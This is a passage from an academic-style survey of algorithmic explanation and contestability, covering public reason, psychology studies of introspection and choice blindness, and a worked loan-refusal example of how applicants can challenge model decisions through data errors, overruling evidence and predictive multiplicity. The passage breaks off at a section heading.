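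In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns uses the idea of public reason to explain what kind of reasons the public should expect. Lazar describes this as an argument based on the rights of decision-subjects. Public reason, which is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, requires those in power to rely on reasons that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for acting on the community's behalf. Evidence that a factor predicts repayment might be part of such a reason, but a lender's conviction that foreigners are dishonest could not be. Lazar thinks reasons may have to meet this standard, but that it probably matters more for them to be on public record, where people can object to them.

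Lazar's argument applies more strongly to a welfare agency than to the invented lender, because a public agency acts in the community's name, while a private company usually acts only with the community's permission. The company must be able to show that it has this permission, but Lazar accepts that the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it. Vredenburgh's argument covers the lender more directly, because it depends on how hard it is for people to do without credit.

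### The value of knowing how to get a different result

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that a causal account has moral value of its own. He defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its results. If she doesn't know what causes them, she doesn't know how to influence them, and so she has less control over her life.

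To separate this problem from others, Vaassen imagines a government that chooses its employees with an algorithm called GOV-1. GOV-1 selects better candidates than any person or rival system could. The public has good reason to trust it, the government answers for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have their cases considered by a non-AI system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an exchange programme, or whether she was wrong to give up her role in the student union for an extra maths course. Vaassen adds that she is less responsible for failing to get the job if she had no way of knowing how to qualify for it.

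This is a convincing reason to give causal accounts even when a decision is well justified. Even if the government proved that GOV-1 picks the best candidates, the student would still not know what to do next year.

But she has to be able to use the causal account. Telling her that her application activated node 64879508 of a neural network would be true but unhelpful. She also has little use for a pattern that holds only in rare circumstances, such as a tiny advantage for foreign-trained lawyers with a certain kind of Twitter name. Vaassen wants explanations to describe robust patterns and offer people several realistic options, because the smallest change may not be the easiest one to make.

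Knowing the causes of a decision does not make the decision right, and it can give a bad rule more influence. If a refused loan applicant learns that the lender penalises people who move, she might turn down a better job in another city to protect her score. Her choice would be informed, and she is better off knowing about the penalty, but she would be arranging her life around a rule that the lender has not justified.

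### Can anyone check a justification without the causes?

A more direct objection is that a justification is worthless if it had nothing to do with the decision. Babic and colleagues reply by comparing justifications to the reasons reviewed by appeal courts. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated him. She may suspect that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, and he may not know his true motives himself, but she still reviews the reasons he wrote.

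They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, but call this an extreme exception. The concession matters because a bribe doesn't make the written reasons any worse. An appeal judge would care about the bribe because it suggests that the original judge didn't decide the case for those reasons.

Something similar could happen if the lender applied the 0.80 threshold only to applicants from one part of town and used 0.65 everywhere else. The applicant's refusal letter would say, accurately, that her score of 0.67 was below the threshold, and the lender could give a respectable financial argument for 0.80. She could discover the unfairness only by finding out how the lender treated other people with the same score.

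Two of the examples in *Justifiability and AI* also support the objection. In one, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, then learns that it has refused Black patients four times as often as White patients. According to Babic and colleagues, the policy may still be justified if the White patients really were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. They therefore need to know what caused the disparity before they can say whether the policy is justified.

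In the other example, an algorithm puts 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger, healthier Black patients in a queue for organs. The paper describes this as hard to justify, but suggests that someone could try if a coin flip had decided each person's place. That defence depends on the draw having been random. A fair draw has about a 1 in 10^29 chance of producing this exact split, so nobody should accept the defence without looking at how the algorithm worked.

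A forum needs enough causal evidence to test the particular justification offered, but these examples do not show that it always needs a complete account of the computation. The hospital could compare its sickness scores with what later happened to the patients, and a regulator could compare the lender's approvals in different parts of town, without examining either model's internal workings.

Lazar makes a broader case against relying on justification alone. People can learn from a justification of the result that the decision was acceptable, but not how the decision-maker reached it or whether it had the authority to do so. He adds that the public may need explanations most when a decision was *not* justified. They have to know who contributed to the outcome and how before they can hold anyone to account for it. They may also want to know whether an engineer chose arbitrarily among several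 equally good models that would have treated some individuals quite differently.

### When a causal account is necessary, and when it is enough

Even a complete causal account cannot justify a decision by itself, because justification also requires a claim about which grounds are good ones. Whether a causal account is necessary depends on what someone wants to do with it.

A person needs a causal account to plan, and it can be enough if it describes changes they can make. People often need less than a full causal account to judge whether a rule is fair. Once people know that lenders penalise those who move, for example, they can debate whether lenders should do so, and most of the evidence they need is about borrowers, not about the model.

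When a decision-maker defends itself by describing what it did, such as "we followed the published rule" or "the draw was random", someone has to check that claim before it can count as a defence. This requires some causal evidence, but that evidence is not enough to justify the decision. A court or regulator also needs some causal evidence, though not only that, to determine who should answer for a decision.

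The refused applicant can use the formula to check the lender's arithmetic and plan her next application. To argue that the refusal was wrong, she also needs the lender's evidence about people who move and its reasons for setting the threshold at 0.80.

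## Whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

A loan officer who refused the applicant in person would probably have given her a sentence or two about her income and debts, and few people would have asked how his brain reached the decision. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that if short statements of reasons are good enough from people, they are good enough from machines, and that demanding more of machines is usually an unjustified double standard.

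### The double-standard argument

Critics of a stricter standard for machines reject the idea that an explanation has to reveal a system's inner workings. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee said that any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be able to give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses of neural networks. Human judges could not meet that standard if it meant tracing the whole process. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence but can't say how her brain weighed them. She may also settle on a fair outcome first and then search old cases for support. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

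The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain behaviour: by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Those reasons explain her evening without an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions call for the same kind of explanation. They argue that software can offer something similar through feature attributions and counterfactual explanations.

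In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation, and they want stricter checks on higher-stakes decisions, whoever makes them. They would also accept tougher rules for machines if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

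People may demand more of machines because they overestimate how well they understand each other. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Emma Young, 2022) describes some evidence for this, from experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on parole, medical scans and hiring. Participants said they understood a human expert's decision process better than an algorithm's. When they first had to explain how each would decide, they became less confident that they understood either, especially the human, and in some cases the gap disappeared.

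### What people know about their own reasons

The classic evidence that people misjudge their own reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

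Another of their experiments is closer to a job interview, and it shows a mistake that an interviewer could make in good faith. Students watched one of two recordings of a teacher with a European accent, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most who saw the friendly version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said that his accent and manner had made them like him less.

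Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by guessing what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. They gave 152 students an emotional passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased that impact. Students who had read the version without the description predicted that it would have almost the same effect.

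Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes, so these studies don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. They accepted that people can be right when the real influence is obvious and plausible, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, not whether they could observe the process itself. That distinction may defend introspection, but it does little to help a rejected candidate who wants to know whether her accent was one of the causes.

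Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was continuing this research despite the article's fame. Their method, choice blindness, tests whether people notice when an experimenter swaps their choice for something else. In the first experiment, which *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises, participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and many explained why they preferred the face in their hand. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, comparisons of the wording found no significant difference between these explanations and those people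 gave for their real choices.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar result from a computerised version in Singapore, where participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps. But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of most of their 64 participants, since pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps even when the participant had not objected. The researchers later asked all the participants which choices had been swapped, and overall they identified 65.5% of the swaps they had let pass.

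That figure combines two very different results. Participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps when the pictures were colour photographs, but only 29% when they were faces, as in the original study. More than a third of the face pairs they identified as swapped had not been. The study therefore casts more doubt on choice blindness in general than on the original result.

Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected when the picture they had chosen was swapped for another, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. Most thought the swap was part of the experiment. They apparently knew the choice was not theirs and defended it anyway, as an official might defend a colleague's decision. This doesn't make stated reasons look more trustworthy.

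The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine listed features, and then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people who saw the same choices, and were paid for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the participants did, so the participants were not simply working out their weights from their own behaviour.

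About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which made their reports easy to get right, but the correlations remained high without those participants. A bigger limitation is that every feature was on the screen, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. A loan officer with a checklist might be equally good at saying how much income counted, but the experiment doesn't show that he would notice the effect of an applicant's accent, which is not on the list.

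### Do stated reasons bind the person who gives them?

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people can be wrong about what caused a decision, but argues that giving a reason affects what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of work experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to make experience count from now on. Her explanation may have been false when she gave it and still become true of her later decisions. By contrast, if a program cites age to explain a risk model's predictions when the model actually uses ethnicity, giving that explanation doesn't change the model, and the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

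The evidence that people later act in line with the reasons they give is mixed. Peters cites a choice-blindness experiment in which people who saw the same faces again kept choosing the ones they had defended. In another, people whose answers to a political question had been secretly reversed still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. But in the Singapore study, the change in preferences lasted only minutes. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports on 88 people whose ratings of faces were secretly altered. Participants missed the change about 41% of the time, but when they learned of it and tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of cases.

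Peters also infers that people mostly follow their stated reasons, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. The lack of accusations is weak evidence for high-stakes decisions, because rejected applicants rarely see each other's files. Even if the recruiter becomes consistent, that helps later candidates but not the one who got a false explanation.

Peters's contrast fits methods such as LIME and SHAP, which leave the model they explain unchanged. It fits language models less well, because the same model can write both the decision and the reason, and whatever it has written affects what it writes next. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) told models to choose secretly from ten options. The instruction created no hidden choice, and the models' later answers were spread across all ten. Once a model had stated a choice, its later preference matched that choice about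 99% of the time, and its explanations followed the choice too. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its earlier answer if that answer was visible to it. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

This consistency normally lasts only while the earlier text is in the model's context. To preserve it, an employer that opens a new session for each candidate would have to copy the stated reason into the instructions or retrain the model on it. The system might then follow its reasons more reliably than a recruiter would, but only because the employer was regulating it. Peters's claim that explanation systems lack self-regulation would therefore still hold, but his claim that human reasons are sometimes a better guide to future decisions might be wrong.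 Researchers could test the second claim by asking recruiters and models for a reason, then giving both new applications that differ only in the factor they named.

### Responsibility for the design

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that a double standard is sometimes justified. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the plane's stability software pushed the nose down because it "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply. That is accurate, but only an explanation of the software's design shows what to fix. Investigators most needed to know that the software relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed.

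People malfunction too, but nobody can yet explain most human decisions by the brain's wiring, or easily change it. Developers can inspect and redesign software, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes them more responsible for what the software does. Zerilli and colleagues agree that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. If software can practically be made more transparent than people, then by the same principle it should be. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat this stricter standard as a default that other considerations can outweigh, such as the loss of a very useful but opaque model.

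The crash shows what engineers and investigators need, but a refused borrower may need something else. Zerilli and colleagues' argument could therefore hold for the letter she receives but not for what the lender must be able to show a regulator.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that explanations in terms of beliefs are always available. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a combination of pixel values such as

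x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

It is hard to say what belief about dogs this would represent. A second program could translate it approximately, but nobody could check whether the translation captured the original. If nobody can check, only a description of the design is left.

Retraining a system to follow its stated reasons would strengthen the argument from control, because it would be one more thing the developer could do. It might weaken the argument about untranslatable features if the stated reasons then reliably predicted the system's decisions, because successful prediction is Dennett's own test for ascribing beliefs. Researchers can measure how reliably the reasons predict decisions and how much of a large network anyone can inspect, which so far is not much. But they can run the same file through a model a thousand times, changing one fact at a time, which wouldn't work with a judge,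 who would remember the defendant. Experiments can't settle whether greater control brings greater responsibility, because that is a moral question.

### Courts, sanctions and repeated errors

Human decision-makers also work within institutions. Peters credits Jocelyn Maclure with the reply that judicial norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds. Lawyers can cross-examine a witness, an employer can dismiss an official, and a judge must take earlier rulings into account.

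Zerilli and colleagues think these checks are weaker than they look. Appeals are limited, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. Groups can also accept empty reasons. In one experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she said she had "to make copies", a reason that applied equally to everyone in the queue. They also argue that people need punishment because, unlike machines, people have motives that can lead them astray.

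That reply overlooks that sanctions are also meant to make someone answer for the result. A lender can be fined whether a clerk or a program refused the loan. An essay on Verfassungsblog recommends keeping the existing human standard of explanation for public agencies that use AI, so that the agency stays fully responsible and people can question it in ordinary language. A language model can also answer questions, and its operator can instruct it to follow earlier decisions, but its answers commit nobody unless the operator stands by them. Researchers can test how well cross-examination or precedent exposes bad reasons given by people and by models.

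Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this makes them equally safe to trust. Human minds evolved slowly and are broadly alike, so their prejudices are at least familiar. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. The Updike experiment gives this some support, since people's mistaken explanations were so ordinary that others could predict them. But Hill does not measure how much more varied machines' errors are. Retraining wouldn't resolve the worry by itself, because each new version might have new faults and would need testing again.

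A single model can also repeat one mistake in every case it handles. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that greater reach means higher stakes, which call for more transparency from people and machines alike. This is a good reason not to single out machines, but it still means demanding more of a nationwide scoring system than of one loan officer. An applicant refused by one prejudiced officer can try another with different prejudices, but she will get the same answer from every lender that uses the same faulty model, as Kyle Behm may have done when employer after employer gave him a personality test. Regulators could check for such repeated refusals by comparing whom different lenders turn down. An advantage of a shared model is that correcting it once corrects it for every later applicant, though somebody has to find the mistake first.

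## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

To get her loan, the refused applicant can accept the refusal, change something about her finances and apply again, or she can argue that the lender should not have refused her. Information that helps with one may be useless for the other.

### Recourse and contestability

A person who is refused a loan may want recourse, which means learning how to qualify when she applies again, or she may want to argue that the refusal was wrong. The second depends on contestability, a decision-subject's ability to show that someone should review or reverse a decision already made. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls recourse forward-looking and contestability backward-looking, and points out that the relationship between applicant and lender also differs. An applicant who wants recourse trusts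 the refusal, and the lender loses little by telling her how to qualify. An applicant who contests the refusal thinks the lender made a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she never finds it, because it could damage the lender's reputation or make it liable.

Recourse can still have a drawback for the lender. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023), which describes work with Damien Garreau and Tim van Erven, shows that a model can become less accurate when many people receive counterfactual explanations. Suppose 100 applicants to the invented lender each have a 10% chance of repaying. The lender refuses them all and is right about 90 of them. If they all follow its advice and just pass the 0.80 threshold, it approves them all and is right about only 80, even though far more of them now repay.

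Someone who contests a decision has to find the error herself, so it matters how much she must prove. Huang and Grote distinguish a *triggering standard*, which requires enough evidence to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard and hold that a serious possibility of error is enough to meet it.

### Three senses of a correct decision

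Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence that meets the higher standard. They ask what should make a decision-maker reverse a decision according to its own aims, and they begin by separating three decisions about the same person. For a loan, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, these are:

- The *normatively correct* decision, d\* = y, where y is 1 if she would in fact repay and 0 if she would not.
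- The *epistemically correct* decision, d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise. Here x is her true data, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those data repays, and τ is the lender's threshold.
- The *actual* decision, d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ is the data in the lender's file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

"Normatively" refers only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, and does not imply that the aim or the threshold is morally justified. An applicant who thinks that lenders should not penalise people for moving has an ethical complaint, and Freiesleben and colleagues set such complaints aside.

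A decision can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. If a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and two-thirds of people with the applicant's data repay, the lender is epistemically correct to refuse them all because their chance of repaying is below the threshold. But the refusal is normatively incorrect for the two-thirds who would have repaid. Nobody can know on the day of the decision whether an applicant will repay, and some mistakes are impossible to foresee, such as refusing someone who seemed very unlikely to repay but would have done so after winning the lottery.

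These definitions give four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | d̂(x̃) ≠ d\* |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data and the true probabilities call for approval | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gets the decision wrong for some set of data close to hers | d̂(x′) ≠ d(x′) for some x′ within a distance ε |
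| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gets the probability wrong for some set of data close to hers | p̂(x′) ≠ p(x′) for some x′ within a distance ε |

The lower two levels give the lender little reason to reverse a refusal, because almost every model is wrong about somebody.

### Why an explanation shows only an error nearby

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find faults in a model by comparing an explanation of it with their own sense of how it ought to behave. Freiesleben and colleagues built an example using German credit data and a decision tree that they deliberately overfitted to the training data. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get and two such similar applications to get the same answer, so the model looks faulty. That still leaves open whether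 the refusal was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the applicant can't tell from this, even if her intuition is sound. For a counterfactual explanation, the argument goes as follows:

1. Compare the applicant with an imaginary twin who asks for 38 more. Assume that they deserve the same decision.
2. The model refuses the applicant and approves the twin.
3. Since they deserve the same decision and got different ones, the model is wrong about one of them.
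4. It could be either. Perhaps the applicant should have got the loan, or perhaps the twin should not have.

When an applicant is refused a loan and a nearly identical applicant gets one, the mistake may be the approval. Suppose applicants differ only in a number x between 0 and 1, which is their true probability of repaying, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. A faulty model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while one with x = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. Both true probabilities are below 0.5, so neither applicant should get a loan. The refused applicant has found a real error in the model, but her own refusal was correct.

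The direction of LIME's line can help show that a model is inaccurate. Suppose that repayment never becomes less likely as x rises, but LIME's line slopes downwards. If the model were accurate throughout the neighbourhood, its estimates could not fall as x rose, so the closest they could come to the line would be to stay flat. The average squared gap between the estimates and the line would then be at least the variance of x's contribution to the line. If the gap is smaller, the model must be inaccurate somewhere nearby. (The proof assumes that LIME varies the inputs independently of each other.) The decision may still be right, however. At x = 0.6, the faulty model's estimates are falling and it gives a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6, but both are above the threshold, so approval is right for this person and for everyone within 0.1 of her.

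The third method, Anchors, comes from the same researchers as LIME. It looks for a few conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases, such as refusing applicants who want a long loan and have little money in the bank. An applicant might contest the refusal by citing a sound rule that people with a certain level of savings deserve approval. If enough similar applicants meet both sets of conditions, the model must be wrong about some of them.

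The claim that the error might lie with somebody else is less convincing here. In the example that Freiesleben and colleagues use to support it, the person whose decision turns out to be correct does not satisfy the rule. If an applicant satisfies a rule that really is sufficient for approval, her refusal was wrong. She can show this with the rule, her own data and the refusal letter, without an anchor. Such rules are also hard to find. For example, a very high salary may seem a sufficient reason to lend to someone, but that person may also have large debts.

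These proofs count against explanations under an overturn standard, but much less so under Huang and Grote's triggering standard, because a lender should have someone review a refusal if its model would have approved the applicant for requesting slightly more money.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

For stronger grounds, Freiesleben and colleagues turn to evidence about the applicant's own case. The simplest is a mistake in the file. Suppose the invented lender recorded a debt ratio of 0.40 because its file still lists a large loan that the applicant has paid off. She actually spends €150 a month on debt, or 0.05 of her income. Her score becomes

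z = −1.0 + 2.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.4, which gives p = 0.802

and she passes the threshold. The lender could object only by doubting its own model. An error is not enough by itself, however. With a true debt ratio of 0.06, p would be 0.799 and the lender would still refuse her. She therefore needs to see the recorded data and to find out what the model does with the corrected figures. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with the wrong answer on his COMPAS form, could see the mistake but could not rerun the score.

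Counterfactual explanations are an unreliable way to discover errors in the records behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She may notice the mistake if the bank tells her the maximum debt-to-income ratio it would have accepted, since hers is already lower, but not if it tells her only that a higher income would have helped. Showing her the record and asking her to check it is a cheaper and more reliable way to find the error.

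A person can also contest a decision by presenting evidence the model never considered. Suppose the applicant has a guarantor, someone who has promised to pay if she does not, but the lender's formula doesn't include guarantors. Of 100 loans to applicants with her other data, about 67 are repaid. Say 20 of those applicants have guarantors, and 18 of their loans are repaid. The refusal was epistemically correct given the three original inputs. Once the lender counts the guarantor, the probability of repayment is 0.90 and the correct decision is approval. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*.

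They base the duty to consider it on the principle of total evidence, which says that people should form beliefs using all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that an ideal decision-maker never makes more mistakes on average after considering extra evidence. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but fails for other thresholds if every mistake counts the same. Suppose the lender approves 200 people who each have an 81% chance of repaying, and 38 default. New evidence then divides them into two groups of 100, in which 79 and 83 people would repay. The lender now refuses the whole first group, including 79 people who would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 17 default. The number of mistakes rises from 38 to 96.

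Extra evidence can't raise the total expected cost of mistakes, provided the threshold reflects what each kind of mistake costs. If a default counts as much as four refusals of creditworthy applicants, in line with the 0.80 threshold, the cost in this example falls from 152 (4 × 38) to 147 (79 + 4 × 17). The lender therefore has a reason to consider all the evidence, but some creditworthy people will be worse off as a result. The applicant will also tend to send only evidence that helps her, so the lender has to allow for what she may have left out.

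Relevant evidence does not always reverse a prediction. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not apply to him. Huang and Grote treat this as a reason to think he is an exception to the model. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so his evidence undermines the basis for the prediction without showing that the prediction is false.

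Lenders rarely have a second model that includes guarantors, medical histories or other evidence an applicant might raise. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the applicant, rather than the lender, must then explain why her evidence shifts the probability enough to change the decision, and that the two sides negotiate. They think the lender should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or its prediction for her is very uncertain.

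### Does disagreement between models oblige the lender to reverse?

The remaining ground is predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement about one person among models that the data support equally well. Suppose the lender could have used this formula, which predicts past repayments just as accurately as its own:

z = −1.4 + 1.1 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 1.0 × debt ratio

For the refused applicant, z is −1.4 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 1.5 and p is 0.82, so the lender would have approved her loan with this formula. Its records give it no reason to prefer either this formula or the one it used to refuse her.

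Developers make many choices when they build a model. Some rest on knowledge of the subject, some on convention, and some are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training process. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to repeat its own process many times with different choices, then tell the applicant how the resulting models split. Suppose 30 out of 100 would approve her and 70 would refuse. If she deserves the loan, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are. Either way, at least 30% are wrong. In general,

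P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about her) ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

This lower bound can never exceed one half. The lender also has to draw the models at random, without looking at her data. Otherwise somebody could keep trying models until one produced the result they wanted. The formula above is open to this suspicion because its purpose here is to approve her.

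Freiesleben and colleagues regard multiplicity as a ground for reversal unless the decision-maker has good reason to think its own model is better. That seems too strong as a general rule. The bound applies to a model drawn at random, not to this particular refusal, and a 30–70 split is compatible with all 70 refusals being correct. Also, if the lender had used the second formula and approved her, the first would have been just as good a reason to take the loan away. If the lender averaged the two formulas' estimates, it would get 0.74 and still refuse her.

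Whether a split between models should change the decision depends on which mistake is worse. A school whose equally good models disagree about whether a student cheated has a strong reason to drop the accusation, because it should not punish someone on conflicting evidence. A lender with a threshold of 0.80 has decided in advance to refuse people it is unsure about. The reason for the split also matters. If the models' estimates are all close to the threshold, the applicant is a borderline case, but if some are far above it and others far below, the lender's data are not enough to determine her risk. A duty to tell her about the split and have a person reconsider her case is easier to defend than a duty to reverse the decision. Even to disclose the split, the lender would have to build many models and check that each met its standards of fairness.

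The second formula gives the applicant a better argument than the disagreement itself. It predicts repayment equally well without using years at the current address, so the lender can no longer say that it needs to count recent moves against people to be accurate.

### Counterfactuals that reveal discrimination

A decision can follow correctly from accurate data and still discriminate. Huang and Grote find counterfactual explanations more useful in such cases. One example is Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers turned down for low-skilled jobs after a personality test. The most important counterfactual in his case is that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. If that is false, it is hard to see how he could complain about the test.

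Even if the counterfactual is true, Behm still has to show that his illness lowered his score, and that the illness has too little to do with the work to be a fair reason for rejection. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that it had not affected his performance. A challenge by an applicant with the same test score and counterfactual but no such reports might fail. A counterfactual that changes only a legally protected characteristic, such as race, might be enough by itself.

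The employers might also have hired Behm if he had had more work experience. Knowing that would have helped him with his next application, but he would have learned nothing from it about the test. Advice about recourse has to concern things people can change, whereas discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race, age or disability. A single counterfactual therefore can't be expected to serve both purposes, and a program that searches for the smallest change may never report the one that matters for a complaint. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. They argue that he may rely on the second fact even if the first involves a smaller change, because how to measure the size of a change is disputable.

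Checking thoroughly for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To detect this, the employer would have to test every combination of changes, which means 7 tests for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten. These tests can still miss a model that uses postcode and school as substitutes for race, because changing someone's recorded race leaves those unchanged.

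### Explanation hacking

A lender that chooses which true counterfactual to report can leave out the awkward ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh named this practice in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) and compare it with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another and publish whichever gives a statistically significant result.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh are particularly critical of recourse because advice about what to change makes the applicant responsible for fixing her situation, which is misleading if the lender should not have refused her. The advice can also steer people toward what suits the lender. For instance, a lender that sells savings accounts might tell every refused applicant to save more, and some of them would rearrange their finances to do so. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim to make people understand the decision.

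Huang and Grote doubt that an explanation that helps someone understand a decision is enough for her to contest it. Suppose a candidate scores below the pass mark mostly because of her short work history, but her race also lowers her score slightly, and without that effect she would have passed. The explanation that best helps her understand the decision might focus on her work history. But she has grounds for complaint if her race made the difference, even if it was a minor factor.

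### Letting people choose the questions

To counter hacking, Huang and Grote propose letting decision-subjects run several counterfactuals of their own instead of waiting for the decision-maker to select one. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a different personality score, and then with a different race, without first being told that a PhD would have helped. Freiesleben and colleagues propose similar access for people who want to try corrected data. People often know relevant facts about their own lives that a program would not test, such as an old illness or a loan they have already repaid.

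If applicants could ask unlimited questions, the answers would reveal too much. The invented lender's formula consists of three weights and a constant, so anyone who knows its general form and can get exact probabilities for four suitable profiles could work out the whole formula. The same principle applies to more complex models, though they take many more questions. The answers may also reveal private information about the people whose records were used to train the model. The lender would therefore have to limit questions, but each one it refuses makes an applicant with a real grievance less likely to find the evidence. Huang and Grote would settle this trade-off case by case, according to how much is at stake.

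People can also use the answers to game the system by changing whatever raises their score without becoming better risks. Huang and Grote note that people who are already well off find this easier, so it could deepen inequality over time. The worry applies more to questions about what to change next time than to questions about what went wrong last time. Someone who gets a lender to correct a wrongly recorded debt ratio, for example, isn't gaming the system. But a lender that answers both kinds of question through the same system can't easily allow only one.

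An applicant who can ask only a few questions has to know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient who sees a doctor about an unexplained headache and knows the details of his own life but not which ones are relevant. Behm might not have realised that his diagnosis had anything to do with a personality test. A case worker who knew the law, the model and earlier complaints could have suggested the connection, much as a doctor asks about sleep or a new job. Vredenburgh had already recommended free expert help of this kind.

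Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. They concede that counterfactual explanations, valued for being cheap and easy to understand, are neither once people need them for a complaint. Some philosophers cite such costs as a reason to reject a right to explanation and rely on independent testing of models instead. Huang and Grote reply that this removes the affected person from the process. Their account covers only fully automated decisions. If an official had the final say, the applicant would also need to find out how the official assessed the model's recommendation.

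### Do explanations lead people to object or to accept?

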